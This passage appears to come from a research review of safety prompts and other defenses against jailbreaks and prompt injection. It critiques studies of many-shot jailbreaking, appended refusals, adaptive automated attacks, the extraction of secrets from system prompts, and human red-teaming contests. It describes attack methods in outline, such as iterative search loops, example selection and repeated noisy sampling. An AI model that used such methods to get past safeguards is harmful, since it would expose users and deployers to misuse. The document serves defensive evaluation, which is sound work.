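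Against attacks with 205 examples, in-context defense reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, a survival ratio of 0.89. The warning reduced it from 61% to 2%, a ratio of 0.03. The results were similar for shorter attacks.

In the study's main text, the 61% refers to requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right. In the earlier table, the rate for deception at 205 examples is 72.7%, while the average over the four categories is 59.2%, much closer to 61%. If so, the result is more impressive, because the warning must have worked on several kinds of harm.

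Judge error can't explain a drop of this size, since the automatic judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 2,000 answers. But because the judge errs on about 2% of answers, when the measured rate is 2%, the true rate could be nearly zero or a few points higher than measured.

The attack in this experiment was static, because the team wrote the prompts beforehand and did not revise them after adding the warning. The team also did not test the warning against the attack combined with a second jailbreak, although they had shown that adding one makes the attack stronger when there is no defense. Anthropic reports the drop to 2% "in one case" and notes that variations of the attack might evade detection.

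It is also unclear whether the warning prevents the attack or only delays it. The team measured success rates with the warning but did not fit $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$. The rate stayed near 2% up to 205 examples. The warning could have flattened the curve, or it could equally have raised $C$ so far that the rise would only begin beyond 205 examples, just as the undefended rates stayed near zero up to eight examples.

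Longer context windows make this a practical question. At about 340 tokens per example, a million-token window holds about 2,900 examples, 14 times as many as the team tested. With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, that increase would cut the negative log-probability by a factor of 3.8. To offset this, the warning would have to raise $C$ by at least the same factor. Measuring the log-probabilities with the warning in place would answer this question without thousands of examples.

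The warning encourages Claude to refuse, but the team did not measure how often Claude then refuses harmless requests, leaving that to future work. They also did not test the warning's two halves separately. In Xie's tests of the self-reminder, the opening half protected better, but those attacks were short. The result may not hold for a 70,000-token attack, where the opening paragraph is far from the model's answer.

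### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the position directly with a defense called SafeEnd. It appends the same exchange after the user's request for every model and attack. In the exchange, someone asks how to get around security checks and an assistant declines in two short sentences.

The team tested four attacks that work through the context, each on requests from two benchmarks. The attacks were many-shot jailbreaking; PANDAS, which refines it by adding affirmations and choosing examples to suit the topic; Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates; and X-Teaming, in which several models plan the conversation together. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average ASR over the eight combinations fell from 76.7% to 2.8%, according to the text. The eight printed rates average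 2.3%, but the error is minor.

The next table shows the results for plain many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench alongside those from Claude 2.0.

| Model and attack | Added text | ASR without it | ASR with it | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0, 205 examples | 20 refusals before the attack | 61% | 54% | 0.89 |
| Claude 2.0, 205 examples | Warning before and after | 61% | 2% | 0.03 |
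| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | In-context defense, 10 refusals | 63.5% | 55.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | Goal prioritization | 63.5% | 52.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | One refusal at the start | 63.5% | 58.0% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | One refusal amid the examples | 63.5% | 42.5% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples | One refusal after the request | 63.5% | 4.2% | 0.07 |

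The same exchange is nearly useless at the start of the context but very effective at the end. The number of refusals matters much less, since ten refusals in the usual in-context defense lowered the attack success rate by only three percentage points more than one refusal at the start. Position could also explain why the warning did so much better than in-context defense on Claude 2.0, because only the warning put text after the request. This is an inference from two studies that used different models, and the warning also differs from the refusals in content.

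The figure for goal prioritization is weak evidence of how well the safety prompt of that name works. Zhang's team added an instruction to the prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues describe generating and ranking five candidate responses, which adds 7.5 seconds per answer. They also cite a paper other than Zhang's for the method.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) hid a harmful request in a long, harmless text and found that the attack's success can depend on where the request appears. It suggests that applications for long documents put the user's query at the end to reduce the risk. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same task came up within a long series of steps. Testing a safety prompt only on short conversations could miss both effects.

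SafeEnd also did well on newer commercial models. On HarmBench, it reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low starting rates suggest that newer models resist the plain attack far better than Claude 2.0 did, although the requests, judges and numbers of examples all differ. Crescendo and X-Teaming still succeeded between 46% and 100% of the time on GPT-4o, but with the appended refusal, both attacks fell to 0.0% on all four models and both benchmarks.

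The sixteen success rates of zero are surprising because these attacks adapt to the model's answers, while the plain many-shot attack cannot adapt and still succeeded about 4% of the time. The result needs independent replication.

The undefended rates are also inconsistent. The main table gives 39.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B with 32 examples, but the text on longer contexts gives 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. For Llama, the table's 63.5% matches the peak in the text, which is reached at 64 examples. The table may therefore show each model's highest rate across several example counts instead of its rate at 32. If 22.0% is correct for Qwen, the survival ratio at 32 examples is about 0.16 instead of 0.09, which is still a large reduction.

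Chen's team measured over-refusal, which the comparisons of handwritten prompts had left out. On XSTest, the share of safe questions refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On OKTest, a set of more everyday questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Scores on two benchmarks for long documents fell by at most 0.7 points. These results make it unlikely that the model ignores the user's request and just repeats the last refusal it read.

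Chen and colleagues don't test an attack aimed at the appended refusal in either the main experiments or the appendix, which covers the benchmarks, the wording of the exchange and the length of the prompts. They leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. Crescendo and X-Teaming adapt to the model's responses, but they don't report changing either attack to exploit the defense. The exchange never varies and the paper prints it in full, so an attacker could write a prompt with this exact ending in mind, or run a search with the ending in place, as GCG and PAIR did to weaken the optimized safety prompts.

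### Whether examples act like fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues developed SafeEnd from a theory that harmful examples in the context act like fine-tuning on the same examples. If this were right, many-shot jailbreaking would be a temporary version of a fine-tuning attack that trains a model to comply, and a refusal in the context would act like a small amount of refusal training. They say they proved this equivalence, but their evidence consists of an observation, a formula from earlier work and an approximation.

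The team placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before one harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In a two-dimensional projection, as the number of examples grew, the activations moved gradually from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. This movement fits the finding by Arditi's team that jailbreaks suppress a refusal direction. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would move the activations the same way, which would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on those examples.

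The formula from earlier work rewrites the effect of each context token on a layer of the model as a small change to that layer's weights. It applies to any text, harmful or not. The formula as printed doesn't include the error that fine-tuning would reduce, so it can't by itself show that the change goes in the same direction as harmful fine-tuning.

The approximation is where fine-tuning comes in. Let $a(\theta)$ be the activation for a request in a model with weights $\theta$. Fine-tuning on one harmful example would move the weights in a direction that makes its harmful answer more likely, and $\bar d$ is the average of these directions over all $N$ examples. In this notation, the team's formula for the activation after the examples is

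$$a_N = a(\theta + \eta\,\bar d) \approx a(\theta) + \eta\,J\,\bar d,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $J$ describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. The first part defines the effect of the examples as a step of fine-tuning, which is the very thing in need of proof. The second part follows from the first if the step is small enough to ignore the higher-order terms. The authors list the approximation among the paper's limitations.

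Even if one accepts the definition, the formula doesn't predict the main findings. The theory was meant to explain why the attack grows stronger with more examples, but the formula averages over the examples, so 16 similar ones would shift the activation no further than one would, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$.

The team's explanation also has trouble accounting for the refusal's position. It treats the total shift at the request as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe one, and a sum doesn't depend on order. Yet the ASR was 58.0% with the refusal at the start and 4.2% with it at the end. Models of this type also compute each token's activation only from that token and earlier ones, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the activations at the request. It can only affect what the model computes afterwards, including the answer. SafeEnd may work very well, but its success doesn't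 support this explanation.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, explain the effect of examples as a change of belief. Suppose a model assumes that the assistant in a conversation is either one that refuses or one that complies, and refusal training has set the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of refusal. If each example of compliance shifts the odds by 10% toward compliance, they are even after 73 examples. If training raises the initial odds to a million to one, reaching even odds still takes only 145 examples. In this invented case, training changes the starting point but not the speed of learning, much as Anil's team found for $C$ and $\alpha$.

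The full formula has separate terms for the initial belief and the efficiency of learning. On GPT-2 models, it was as accurate as existing scaling laws. Arora and colleagues also trained models to suppress a behavior and then used examples to bring it back. They report that the formula accurately predicted when the behavior would return, both in these models and in real chat models on a many-shot jailbreaking dataset.

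This account could explain why a single refusal outweighs dozens of harmful examples, since an assistant that always complies would almost never refuse. But in its simple form, it also fails to explain why position matters, because a piece of evidence has the same weight wherever it appears.

Anil and colleagues offer a third explanation, a simplified model in which one attention head averages over the examples. Random differences between examples average out, so the gap between the probability of success and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This derivation yields a power law without invoking fine-tuning, but it predicts a single exponent, whereas the measured exponent varied with model size. The team did not test whether real models use this mechanism, but they show that performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also follows power laws. If the same mechanism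 is behind both, a defense that stops a model from learning from harmful examples may also make it worse at learning from useful ones.

### A few well-chosen examples

All these attacks used many examples, and most did not select them for effectiveness. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attack works with eight or fewer examples if a program chooses them. The program draws examples from a pool, swaps one at random and keeps the swap if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a compliant word. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The team also adapted the format of the examples to each model.

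They tested the attack on Llama 2 7B, now an old model, with 50 harmful requests and up to three runs of the search for each. With eight chosen examples, the attack succeeded on 94% to 96% of the requests, whether the model had no added safety prompt, the self-reminder, or in-context defense with one, two or four refusals. Without the search, eight examples succeeded on only 38% of the requests when the model had no added safety prompt, so choosing the examples accounted for most of the attack's success.

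In-context defense helped against the shortest attack. When the attacker had two chosen examples, four refusals cut the success rate from 58% to 16%, a survival ratio of 0.28. The ratio rose to 0.90 against four examples and 1 against eight, so the attacker needed a few more examples to overcome the refusals. A deployer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider a defense impractical if it has to grow with the attack. The self-reminder gave no protection at any attack length and may have helped the attacker with two examples, whose success rate rose from 58% to 74%.

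Llama 2 had resisted the plain few-shot attack almost completely in earlier work, and Zheng and colleagues confirmed this before they added the search and the change of format. Testing only the plain version would have overstated the robustness of the model and of any safety prompt added to it. Researchers have so far tested the warning on Claude 2.0 and SafeEnd's appended refusal against larger numbers of examples, but neither team searched for examples that work with the defense in place.

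## Automated attacks adapted to the defense

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, three of them safety prompts, with programs that revised their attacks based on the defended system's responses. Most of these defenses had shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' tests, but Nasr's team raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

### Four steps in a loop

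Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the program that writes them, in light of the scores.

If the goal is to get a forbidden recipe for plum cake, a candidate prompt that gets a flat refusal scores low, and one that gets a list of ingredients without quantities scores higher. The next round then builds on the higher-scoring prompt. This partial credit is essential because, if the score recorded only success or failure, the program would be guessing at random until its first success.

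| Version | What it proposes | How it scores a candidate | What it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Replacement tokens for an adversarial suffix | Probability of a harmful target text | The suffix |
| Reinforcement learning | Texts written by an attacker model | For jailbreaks, probability of the target text plus a harm classifier's score | The attacker model's weights |
| Search | Rewritten versions of earlier attempts | A critic model's written feedback and a grade from 1 to 10 | A database of attempts |

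The team used the gradient version, GCG, only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with readable text.

In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker is a language model without refusal training. It proposes a text, reads the target's answer and the score, and tries again. The team ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each request, or 160 tries, and adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The attacker also received the methods section of the defense's paper.

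The search version does not change the attacker's weights. The program picks several past attempts from its database, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new candidates based on them. The database keeps the best attempts of different lengths and styles so the search doesn't narrow to variations on one idea. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

An attacker that optimizes a score will also exploit flaws in it. Against one trained defense, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score but showed nothing about the defense. The team therefore checked the attacks by hand.

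### Results for the three safety prompts

Nasr's team tested three safety prompts, but only RPO, the optimized suffix from Zhou's team, against jailbreaks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack reached an ASR of 98% and the gradient attack reached 96%. The paper doesn't give the rates for the same attacks without RPO, but no rate can exceed 100%, so the survival ratio under reinforcement learning is at least 0.98. It is unknown whether RPO made the attacker work longer to reach these rates.

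The team tested Spotlighting and sandwiching against prompt injection on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The static attack was a fixed template supplied with the benchmark. Each cell lists the figures for no defense, Spotlighting and sandwiching, in that order.

| Model | ASR, static attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 28% / 21% | 100% / 99% / 95% | 13 / 14 / 14 |
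| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 28% / 25% | 100% / 99% / 100% | 14 / 14 / 17 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 1% / 4% | 96% / 99% / 99% | 37 / 37 / 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 0% / 0% | 75% / 47% / 69% | 58 / 73.5 / 38 |

In the main text, the team summarizes these results as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without any added prompt. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama, the two safety prompts did little even against the static template. The contrast between static and adaptive attacks on these prompts is therefore smaller than the summary suggests, because the prompts gave most models little protection to begin with.

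GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the summary in the opposite direction. The search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios without a defense and in 47% with Spotlighting, a survival ratio of 0.63. If the 80 scenarios are independent, the standard error of that 28-point difference is about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With sandwiching, the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

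The team concludes that prompting defenses make models no more robust than they are without a defense. This is right for three of the models, but too strong for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. The team expects a larger budget would raise the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The AgentDojo figures don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, where a sandwiched prohibition contradicts the request itself. The model has also been trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas many AgentDojo injections ask for something innocuous, such as sending a short email to the wrong person. Both differences could make jailbreaks harder than injections.

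However, a jailbreaker controls the entire user message and can continue the conversation, while an injector controls only a passage in a document or tool result. It's hard to say which set of differences matters more.

On Gemini and Llama, the search typically got around the repeated task in sandwiching within about 15 queries, so late position alone is a poor reason to expect a rule to hold. SafeEnd also relies on position, which makes its lack of an adaptive test more serious.

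### Trained defenses and filters in the same study

Defenses that change the model's weights did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, and in every case against StruQ, which trains them to resist prompt injection. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%.

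Four of the defenses were filters, separate models that inspect text for attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of them and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Safety prompts tend to have little effect on ordinary tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting had a similar survival ratio to PIGuard (0.63 compared with 0.65) without reducing the number of completed tasks.

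Another defense, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without information about how it worked. When the team supplied that information, the search found a way to make the model behave differently in the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

Some developers have claimed that their filters withstand adaptive attacks. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports this for small models trained to check each message alongside the main model. Nasr's team didn't test this filter, and their results on the other four don't show whether it would hold. Those results are a good reason to ask who designed the adaptive attack and how long it ran.

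### Computing power and the attacker's cost

Nasr's team deliberately assumed ample computing power, so an obvious objection is that almost any defense will fail if the attacker has unlimited resources. The team wanted to know whether a defense works, and they say they weren't trying to measure how hard each one is to break. They accept that security can rest on computation, as encryption does, but only when breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours provides no such security.

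This is a fair standard for a claim of robustness, but a deployer may only want to make jailbreaks slow enough that most people give up or monitoring catches them. That deployer needs to know how many more attempts an attacker needs, which a high final attack success rate doesn't show. The team also chose the attack it considered most promising for each defense instead of running every attack against every defense, and it warns against comparing the resulting rates.

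In the AgentDojo scenarios, the median number of queries to the first successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a defense and 14 with either safety prompt. The prompts hardly slowed the attacker down, and sending 14 queries takes little computing power.

The query counts for GPT-5 Mini are harder to interpret because the median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. If a defense completely blocks the difficult scenarios, only the easy ones are counted and the median can fall. This may be why the attack appears to need fewer queries with sandwiching (38) than without a defense (58). A median over all scenarios would count each failure as more than 800 queries. That median is above 800 with Spotlighting, because the search failed in over half of the scenarios, and below 800 without a defense, because three quarters succeeded. Spotlighting therefore made the attack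 on this model substantially harder, which the published median of 73.5 does not reflect.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a safety prompt cuts the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 0.5%, and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts per request | ASR without safety prompt | ASR with safety prompt | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
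| 100 | 87% | 39% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |

The safety prompt roughly quadruples the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success, from 35 to 139. It protects better against manual attacks than automated ones, because someone typing messages by hand may give up well before 139 attempts, while a script will keep running.

The table assumes that all requests are equally easy to jailbreak, which is wrong in practice. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that adds random noise to a harmful request and samples an answer, over and over. He borrowed a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of different depths. The chance that one noisy version of a request gets a harmful answer is

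$$p = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, $\eta$ is an additional barrier that depends on the particular noise, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model samples. Averaging over the noise gives each request an effective barrier $E$ and an average chance of $e^{-E}$ per attempt. Across requests, $E$ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the ASR after $N$ attempts is approximately

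$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-E}\right)\right],$$

with the average taken over requests.

Biroli estimates $\mu = 4.40$ and $\sigma = 1.76$ for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 2.5. With these values, a typical request succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts. The rate is about 7% for a request one standard deviation easier and about 0.2% for one a standard deviation harder. The average over all requests is about 5%. If every request had that average chance, over 99% would succeed within 100 attempts. With the estimated spread, the formula gives about 63% after 100 attempts and 93% after 1,000, because a small group of easy requests raises the average and the hard ones need many more attempts.

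The spread differs between models. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, $\sigma$ is only 0.55, so the requests have more similar odds of success and assuming equal odds causes less error. A tester can't know how large the spread is without recording how often each request succeeds.

Earlier work often fitted a power law with a fixed exponent to the growth in success and extrapolated it to larger budgets. Biroli found that the exponent keeps changing with $N$. He fitted his own formula to results from at most 100 noisy versions per request on two Qwen models, then used it to predict the results for up to 10,000. The formula's estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for an earlier formula that leads to a fixed exponent.

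These experiments covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added the noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which users of a commercial assistant can't do. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. A human who checked flagged answers blind found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a second judge, the HarmBench classifier. The 5% above is therefore not an estimate of real harm, though the curve kept its shape under both judges.

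Because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, two safety prompts with the same survival ratio per attempt can differ greatly in how well they protect against repeated attempts. Suppose that without a safety prompt, attacks succeed 10% of the time on 20 of 100 requests and practically never on the other 80, for an average of 2%. One safety prompt lowers the success rate on each of the 20 to 2.5%. Another blocks all attacks on 15 of them and has no effect on the other five. Both reduce the average to 0.5%, but after 100 attempts per request, the attacker has broken about 18 requests with the first prompt and five with the second. Biroli compared models rather than safety prompts, so it is an open question which case is more realistic.

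His formula also requires independent attempts, and he notes that it doesn't describe GCG or PAIR. An adaptive attacker learns from failure, so its chance of success can rise over repeated attempts. A long run of failures is then weaker evidence of safety than it would be under random sampling.

### Adaptive tests from 2026

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several defenses lasted against an automated attacker. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets, such as an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attacker tried to extract them with ten attacks per round. The model's own safety filters were off. They call this prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so the setup is closer to a jailbreak than AgentDojo is.

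The undefended model revealed everything almost immediately. Rules in the system prompt against revealing credentials held for 49 rounds, and security rules at both the start and end of the prompt held for 277. In every campaign that broke a defense, the attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then succeeded abruptly, so a test of 25 rounds would have made these defenses look fairly safe.

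The team draws few conclusions about why the repeated rules lasted longer, and the ranking is unreliable if each figure comes from a single campaign. If the chance of a break were the same in every round, a single wait of 277 rounds would be consistent with a true average of about 75 to 11,000 rounds, and a wait of 49 with an average of about 13 to 1,900. These ranges overlap so much that a second run could easily change the order.

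One configuration tested by Deep and colleagues did not break, although they conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually did. It combined all the prompt-based defenses with a filter on incoming messages, and over 5,000 attacks it leaked a few fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets. This is the study's best result for layered safety prompts, but it can't be attributed to the prompts alone because the filter was also in place.

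They recommend checking the model's output with ordinary code instead, because such a filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result follows largely from the test design, since the filter blocks answers that contain text from the system prompt and the scoring counts a leak only when it finds the same kind of exact match. A secret in altered spelling could pass the filter without being counted as a leak. Jailbreaks are also harder to catch this way, since no list could contain every harmful answer. More generally, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers have used only fixed benchmarks, not attackers who know the defense, to test defenses that control a model's actions from outside.

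In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on jailbreaks. They wrote a safety prompt that covers common kinds of harm and refined it in pilot runs. An automated attacker called GALA then attacked nine models with and without the prompt. GALA plans a conversation and adjusts its plan based on the target's answers, and it had up to eight turns per conversation and three retries per request.

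On the eight open models, the average ASR per request fell from 89.6% to 60.8%, a survival ratio of 0.68. The prompt helped Llama 3.1 8B most (85% to 39%) and Phi-3.5-mini least (93% to 73%). On GPT-5.5, the only commercial model and by far the newest, ASR fell from 79% to 55% on one benchmark and from 86% to 58% on another. These reductions are far smaller than the ones Xie's team reported for the self-reminder in 2023, and the attacks still succeeded on more than half of the requests.

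Rahman's own attack, which stores tactics from earlier runs and returns to a promising point in a failed conversation, reached an ASR of 70.6% on the eight open models with the safety prompt in place. The team didn't report its rate without the prompt, but by the same reasoning as for RPO, the survival ratio is at least 0.71. The ASR was 65% when a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the attacks and 76% when one with 8 billion did. Stronger models mostly refused to write attacks, so these figures probably understate what a capable attacker could achieve.

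The judge's verdicts in this study deserve some caution. The team compared them with human labels on 279 conversations and estimated a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%. But that check covered whether an answer broke the rules at all, while the ASR counts only severe violations. Applying the error rates to the undefended result, using the formula for measured ASR, gives an impossible true rate of 106%, so they evidently don't carry over, perhaps because the judge had several chances to err in each conversation. The judge also gave the attacker feedback after every turn, so the attacker could have learned to trigger false positives.

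*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) follows up on Nasr's study and shares three authors with it. The researchers ran 16 AI agents at a time, which shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts while searching for an injection. The agents had a combined 320 queries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the injection had to get the target to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task.

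Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target. When Argon was also the attacker, the target withstood 87% of the scenarios for 150 queries but only 66% for the full budget. Against three weaker Gemini models, it withstood all 100 scenarios for 150 queries, so a tester with access only to those attackers would have reported a perfect score. Three recent open models, including Kimi K3, withstood 1% of the scenarios at the full budget. These results show how much a score depends on the attacker's skill and budget, but they don't measure the effect of a safety prompt, because the team tested the models without added defenses.

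The team also found earlier adaptive attacks hard to reproduce, because most researchers keep their code private to prevent misuse. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional defenses switched on, using the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from Nasr's study. The one open-source attack they could run succeeded in only 2 scenarios, and their own attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. Nasr's search had broken all 80 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them within 13 queries. The rates from 2025 clearly don't describe newer systems, but this isn't a failed replication, because the attackers and defenses differ.

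### What a convincing test needs

To adapt to the defense, an attacker has to optimize the attack with the safety prompt in place, as PAIR did when it defeated Xiong's defensive patch on Mistral. The attacker should also know how the defense works, since this knowledge alone raised the attack success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

As a control, testers then have to run the same search, with the same effort, without the safety prompt. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios against sandwiching and in 75% without the safety prompt. Readers who saw only the first figure might credit the prompt with stopping the other 31%. The control matters less when the defended rate is close to 100%, because the survival ratio is then close to 1. Even then, testers need a control to tell whether the prompt slowed the attacker down.

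A stated attack budget covers the number of queries to the target, the model that writes the attacks and any computation done beforehand. The most useful result is a plot of attack success against the number of queries, with and without the safety prompt. Requests for which no attack succeeded count as unfinished searches. Comparing the two curves shows whether the prompt delays all attacks by some factor or stops some of them permanently. Each search needs several runs because the result of a single run depends on luck.

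People have to check the judge's verdicts under both conditions. An adaptive attack elicits whatever answers the judge scores as harmful, including some that only look harmful, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers may not hold for these.

| Test | Attack adapted with defense in place | Undefended control | Budget | Check on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, RPO, jailbreaks | Yes | No | Partly stated | By hand |
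| Nasr and colleagues, sandwiching and Spotlighting, injection | Yes | Yes | 800 queries | Automatic record of tool calls, plus a check by hand |
| Deep and colleagues, rules in the system prompt, secrets | Yes | Yes | Up to 500 rounds of ten attacks | Exact text match only |
| Rahman and colleagues, GALA, jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Eight turns, three retries | Human labels, but for a different threshold |
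| Rahman and colleagues, ATTCK-R, jailbreaks | Yes | No | Eight turns, three retries | Human labels, but for a different threshold |

The GALA comparison comes closest to meeting all four requirements for testing a handwritten safety prompt against jailbreaks. Its attacker responded to the target's answers but wasn't designed around the prompt's wording, so an attacker who had read the prompt might do better. None of these tests uses an adaptive jailbreak against the self-reminder, in-context defense or a prohibition repeated after the user's message.

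## Human red-teaming and developers' own tests

People often find attacks that an automated search misses, so Nasr and colleagues also held a red-teaming competition in which over 500 people tried to break defended models for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo scenarios, watched how the model reasoned and which tools it called, and revised their injections. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

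These totals don't show which safety prompt is stronger, because the two were tested in different scenarios. The totals also count successful texts rather than people. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens, and the shortest successful attack in each challenge won $200, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

### The same scenario with and without the safety prompt

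For each defense, the team picked one scenario and ran it with and without the defense. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded without and with the safety prompt, with the survival ratio in brackets. The GPT-5 Mini rates are too small and too coarsely rounded for a ratio to mean much.

| Model | Sandwiching | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14.3% to 7.8% (0.55) | 10.9% to 2.7% (0.25) |
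| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.4% to 3.0% (0.68) | 28.8% to 43.7% (1.52) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 5.3% to 12.0% (2.26) | 10.7% to 21.4% (2.00) |
| Command A Reasoning | 4.3% to 6.5% (1.51) | 20.5% to 32.8% (1.60) |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 0.2% to 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.9% |

In seven of the twelve comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the safety prompt than without it. The prompts may not have helped the attackers, since anyone who had beaten the undefended model could paste the same text into the defended version, and one skilled person refining a working attack could raise the rate considerably. The team doesn't report how many submissions each rate is based on. Only Grok 4 had lower rates with both prompts, and each prompt was tested in just one scenario, so it's hard to know whether that result would hold in others.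 Even so, a prompt that stopped most human attacks on most models would have lowered the rates far more consistently.

The participants didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defense might be in place, so they couldn't tailor their attacks to the wording of the safety prompt. Nasr's team recommends that companies give human testers the details of every defense.

### Hundreds of attackers counted as one

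The team could compare people with its automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario (100%), while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). The scenarios include filters and MELON as well as the two safety prompts, so the 100% isn't a result for safety prompts alone.

The pooled rate also differs from a typical attacker's success rate, because it rises with the number of attackers as well as the number of tries. If 300 people attack each scenario and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%. The group would have a 93% chance of breaking all 29 scenarios, although the average member would break fewer than one.

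Individual results in the competition were well below 100%. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would raise its score, just as adding people raises the group's score.

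*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports how individual players did in a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. Pooling the players would hide this difference, because both tasks would count as solved if any player solved them.

The individual rate is relevant to a deployer when attackers work alone. When they share working jailbreaks, as people did on Jailbreak Chat, the group rate is more relevant because everyone can start from the group's best attempt.

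### Company policies as targets

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a larger competition. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make AI agents (models that act through tools such as email or a database) break policies that a company might set for them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation that the organizers had set as a goal.

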